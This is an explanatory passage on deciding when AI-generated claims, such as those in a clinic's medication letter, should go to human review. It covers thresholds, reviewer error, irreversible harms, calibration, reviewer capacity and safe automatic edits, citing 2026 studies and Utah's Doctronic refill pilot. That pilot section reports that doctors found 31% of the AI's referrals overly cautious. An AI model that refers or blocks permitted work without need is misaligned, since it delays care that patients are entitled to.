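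A high threshold on an unproven score can let too many errors through. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), the limit was 5% errors among released answers. Requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 gave an error rate of 5.72%. A release policy chosen with the help of expert evaluations lowered the rate to 1.20%, but released only a quarter of the cases.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

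If the reviewer is right with probability a, and a reviewer's error costs as much as the model's, the threshold falls to a − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). In the clinic's example, the threshold is 0.93 for a reviewer who is right 95% of the time. Fewer claims are worth sending to a less accurate reviewer.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases sent for review. They tested this with a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The program was right on 93% of the days it referred for review. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, whereas real ones probably make more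 mistakes on the hard cases that a program refers.

Yu and colleagues also assigned a penalty of 100 to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" needs review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, while a prediction of "too warm" needs it only above 33%. A clinic could likewise require review at a much lower chance of error for blood thinners than for the spelling of a street name.

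Calibration mattered more than how well a score ranked errors. A model that combined six warning signals ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but its decisions cost more (0.57 per day against 0.42). When the researchers deliberately made the program overconfident, the plain confidence rule cost 1.48 per day, whereas reviewing every day would have cost 1.00.

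### Irreversible actions and harmful delays

The cost of an error depends on whether anyone can still undo it. A wrong dose in a draft list might cost the clinic 50, because somebody can correct it before the letter goes out. With a review cost of 20, the threshold is 0.6. If the patient could take the double dose and bleed, the clinic might put the cost at 100,000, which raises the threshold to 0.9998.

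It would be hard for any clinic to show that its scores are reliable at that level. If a sample of n released claims contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing an error rate below 0.02% would therefore take about 15,000 checked claims with no errors. For actions like these, the clinic should require review whatever the score.

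Lin and colleagues add that the decision to step in should depend on whether doing so now would change the outcome, more than on the chance of failure. A check just before the letter leaves can still protect the patient, but a week later it would be too late to stop the first doses.

Holding back a correct answer can also do harm, which the simple threshold ignores. Suppose that a delay costs 100 whenever the claim was right all along. Review then costs 20 + 100p on average, and releasing is at least as cheap when

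p ≥ (cost of an error − cost of review) ÷ (cost of an error + cost of delay)

With an error penalty of 1,000, this lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.89. A patient who has run out of a blood thinner could be in more danger from waiting for a perfect letter than from an imperfect one.

### More doubtful cases than reviewers

A confidence threshold can easily send people more cases than they can review. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system for inspecting metal surfaces sent 237 of 270 cases (88%) to a person because their confidence was below 0.90. Only two of those were errors, and both were among the 14 cases with a confidence below 0.60. The 33 cases that skipped review were all correct, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

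It is tempting to conclude that a threshold of 0.60 would have been enough. But a threshold chosen after seeing the errors usually looks better than it would on new cases. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured this on six kinds of document work in finance, with four models and a limit of 1% errors after review. Ahuja set each threshold on half the cases and applied it to the other half:

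| Version of the tool | Output that needs review | Stayed within the error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers only | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

With hindsight, only 40% of the second version's output would have seemed to need review. The clearer objection to the self-checking version is that it took almost twice as long for a small saving. Ahuja singles it out for failing to stay within the limit, but the second version failed nearly as often. All of the first version's output needs review because reviewers have no scores to sort by.

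Past corrections can provide a better score than the model's own confidence. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini decide when a cancer patient's change of drugs counted as a new stage of treatment. Their system groups similar changes and estimates the chance that the model is wrong as

(decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions reviewed + 4)

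Suppose the starting estimate of the overturn rate is 20%, weighted as if it came from four reviews. If clinicians have reviewed 16 similar decisions and overturned one, the new estimate is (0.8 + 1)/(4 + 16), or 9%. The starting estimate is based on how consistently clinicians decide cases of that kind, and it matters less as reviews accumulate.

The researchers simulated the process on 136 patients whose records clinicians had already assessed. They measured what share of patients someone would have to review to leave undetected errors in no more than 5% of the whole group. Their method required reviewing 44.6%, compared with 62.2% for the model's stated confidence and 81.9% for random selection. A reviewer who already knew which patients had errors would have had to review 29.8%. The gain is possible because the errors clustered. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of all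 changes but only 5% of the errors. The clinic might find a similar cluster among reduced doses.

For some models, internal activations also help with the choice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared scores for financial answers when people could review only a fifth of the answers. A probe of these activations caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than the probability of "True" did for Qwen3-8B, and 12 points more for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did no better than a combination of scores from the model's outputs.

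Even when a confidence score is useful, many of the items it flags for review are correct. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked the 40 lowest-confidence items extracted from clinical trial plans and found that 35 were correct.

The riskiest claim is also not always the best use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

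(chance of being wrong × ease of repair × seriousness) ÷ cost of review

The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Almost all of the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by this formula. But only about 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk alone had a correction that followed directly from the evidence, compared with about 102 of those selected by the formula.

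The second ranking allowed those repairs but left more of the serious errors unread. It picked 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the answers that stretched a finding beyond its scope. The test also gave reviewers no credit for withholding a wrong answer. Its results suggest a different division of labour, in which a program repairs the numbers that have an exact match in the source and people spend their time on claims that no rule can settle.

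### Referral in practice

Utah has been running a pilot of this kind since January 2026. An AI from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew any of 191 common medicines, and either recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

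For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals and 280 referrals. The first doctor wanted more information on about 65 of the renewals, and no second doctor approved about 22 of those either. About 87 of the referrals were unnecessary. If doctors saw only the referrals, they would have 72% fewer cases to read, and about 22 to 65 questionable renewals would go through.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although an independent evaluation has begun. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The pilot has also not yet shown that the AI saves work, because a clinician still has to authorise every request in the first phase. In the second phase, the company plans to check 10% of cases.

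The state accepts the unnecessary referrals for now. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet, which calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system but adds that reducing it safely would improve access to care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs, so the pilot doesn't rely on the AI's judgement for those.

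Referral saves much less work when the tools are weak. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested tools for detecting medical hazards in messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The safest arrangement sent a message to a clinician if at least two tools flagged it. It missed 5 hazards per 1,000 messages but sent 878 of the 1,000 to a clinician. About 4% of the 122 messages that skipped review therefore contained a hazard, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.98 would have to read those too.

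Image classifiers, which are not language models, have sorted some chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, cites a study of more than half a million real cases in which software did this for 54.8% of X-rays. Across the studies in the review, such software detected 97.8% of abnormal X-rays on average. But the share it handled alone ranged from 15% to almost 100%, mainly because some groups of patients were much healthier than others. A clinic therefore can't assume that software will handle the same share of its X-rays as it did at another hospital.

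### Correcting only the flagged items

Reviewing only flagged items makes sense only if the rest are good enough. In *AUTOARABIC*, Eltahir, Sarraj and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate 40,144 video captions from English into Arabic. GPT-4o flagged likely errors, and native speakers reviewed every caption. The researchers then trained video search systems on the raw translations, on a version with only the flagged captions corrected, and on the fully corrected version. The table shows how often each system ranked the right result first.

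| Search and model | Raw | Only flagged captions corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, larger model | 12.0% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| Text to video, smaller model | 11.8% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| Video to text, larger model | 13.1% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Video to text, smaller model | 13.0% | 12.9% | 14.2% |

Full correction did best in all four comparisons. Correcting only the flagged captions beat the raw translations in just one, although the paper's abstract describes a steady improvement with more correction. The smaller model's drops in score amount to one or two of about 1,000 test videos, so they may be due to chance.

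The result is still surprising because, according to the paper, GPT-4o found over 97% of the mistakes, so correcting the flagged captions should have brought most of the benefit. Perhaps the reviewers also improved captions that had no flag, or perhaps the mixture of corrected and raw captions was less consistent training data. The experiment measured how well a search system learned, and only 1.8% of the captions contained a hallucination, so it is weak evidence of how many false claims would remain in a medical letter. It does show that the finished product needs to be tested even when the detector scores well.

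### Edits that can be automatic

The most common fault in the captions was inconsistent use of diacritics, the small marks that show vowels in Arabic. The researchers removed all the diacritics with a simple program, which cut the share of captions needing correction from 41.7% to 22.9% without asking a model to rewrite anything.

An automatic edit is reasonable if a fixed rule can confirm the result and the clinic can restore the original. Changing "2.5mg" to "2.5 mg" qualifies. So does replacing a mistyped temperature with the thermometer's recorded value, if the entry links to that reading. A rule can't safely change 5 mg of apixaban to 2.5 mg, because finding "2.5" in the transcript doesn't prove that the doctor settled on that dose.

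The program should log the old text, the new text, the rule it applied and the time, so that the edit is not silent and staff can reverse every change if a rule is faulty. The log also lets the clinic measure how often edits spoil correct entries, which accounted for the difference between 9.15 and 4.9 errors among the 200 claims. If staff check 300 random edits and find no spoiled entries, the true rate is probably below 1%. A rule that fails this check should go back to flagging.

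In the clinic's letter, "twice daily" can pass because it matches the transcript, and a program can tidy the spacing in the dose. The diagnosis of atrial fibrillation needs a flag because it is unsupported but not contradicted. The conflict over the dose should stop the letter until the doctor answers. If the patient is about to run out of tablets, somebody should phone the doctor instead of leaving the question in a queue.
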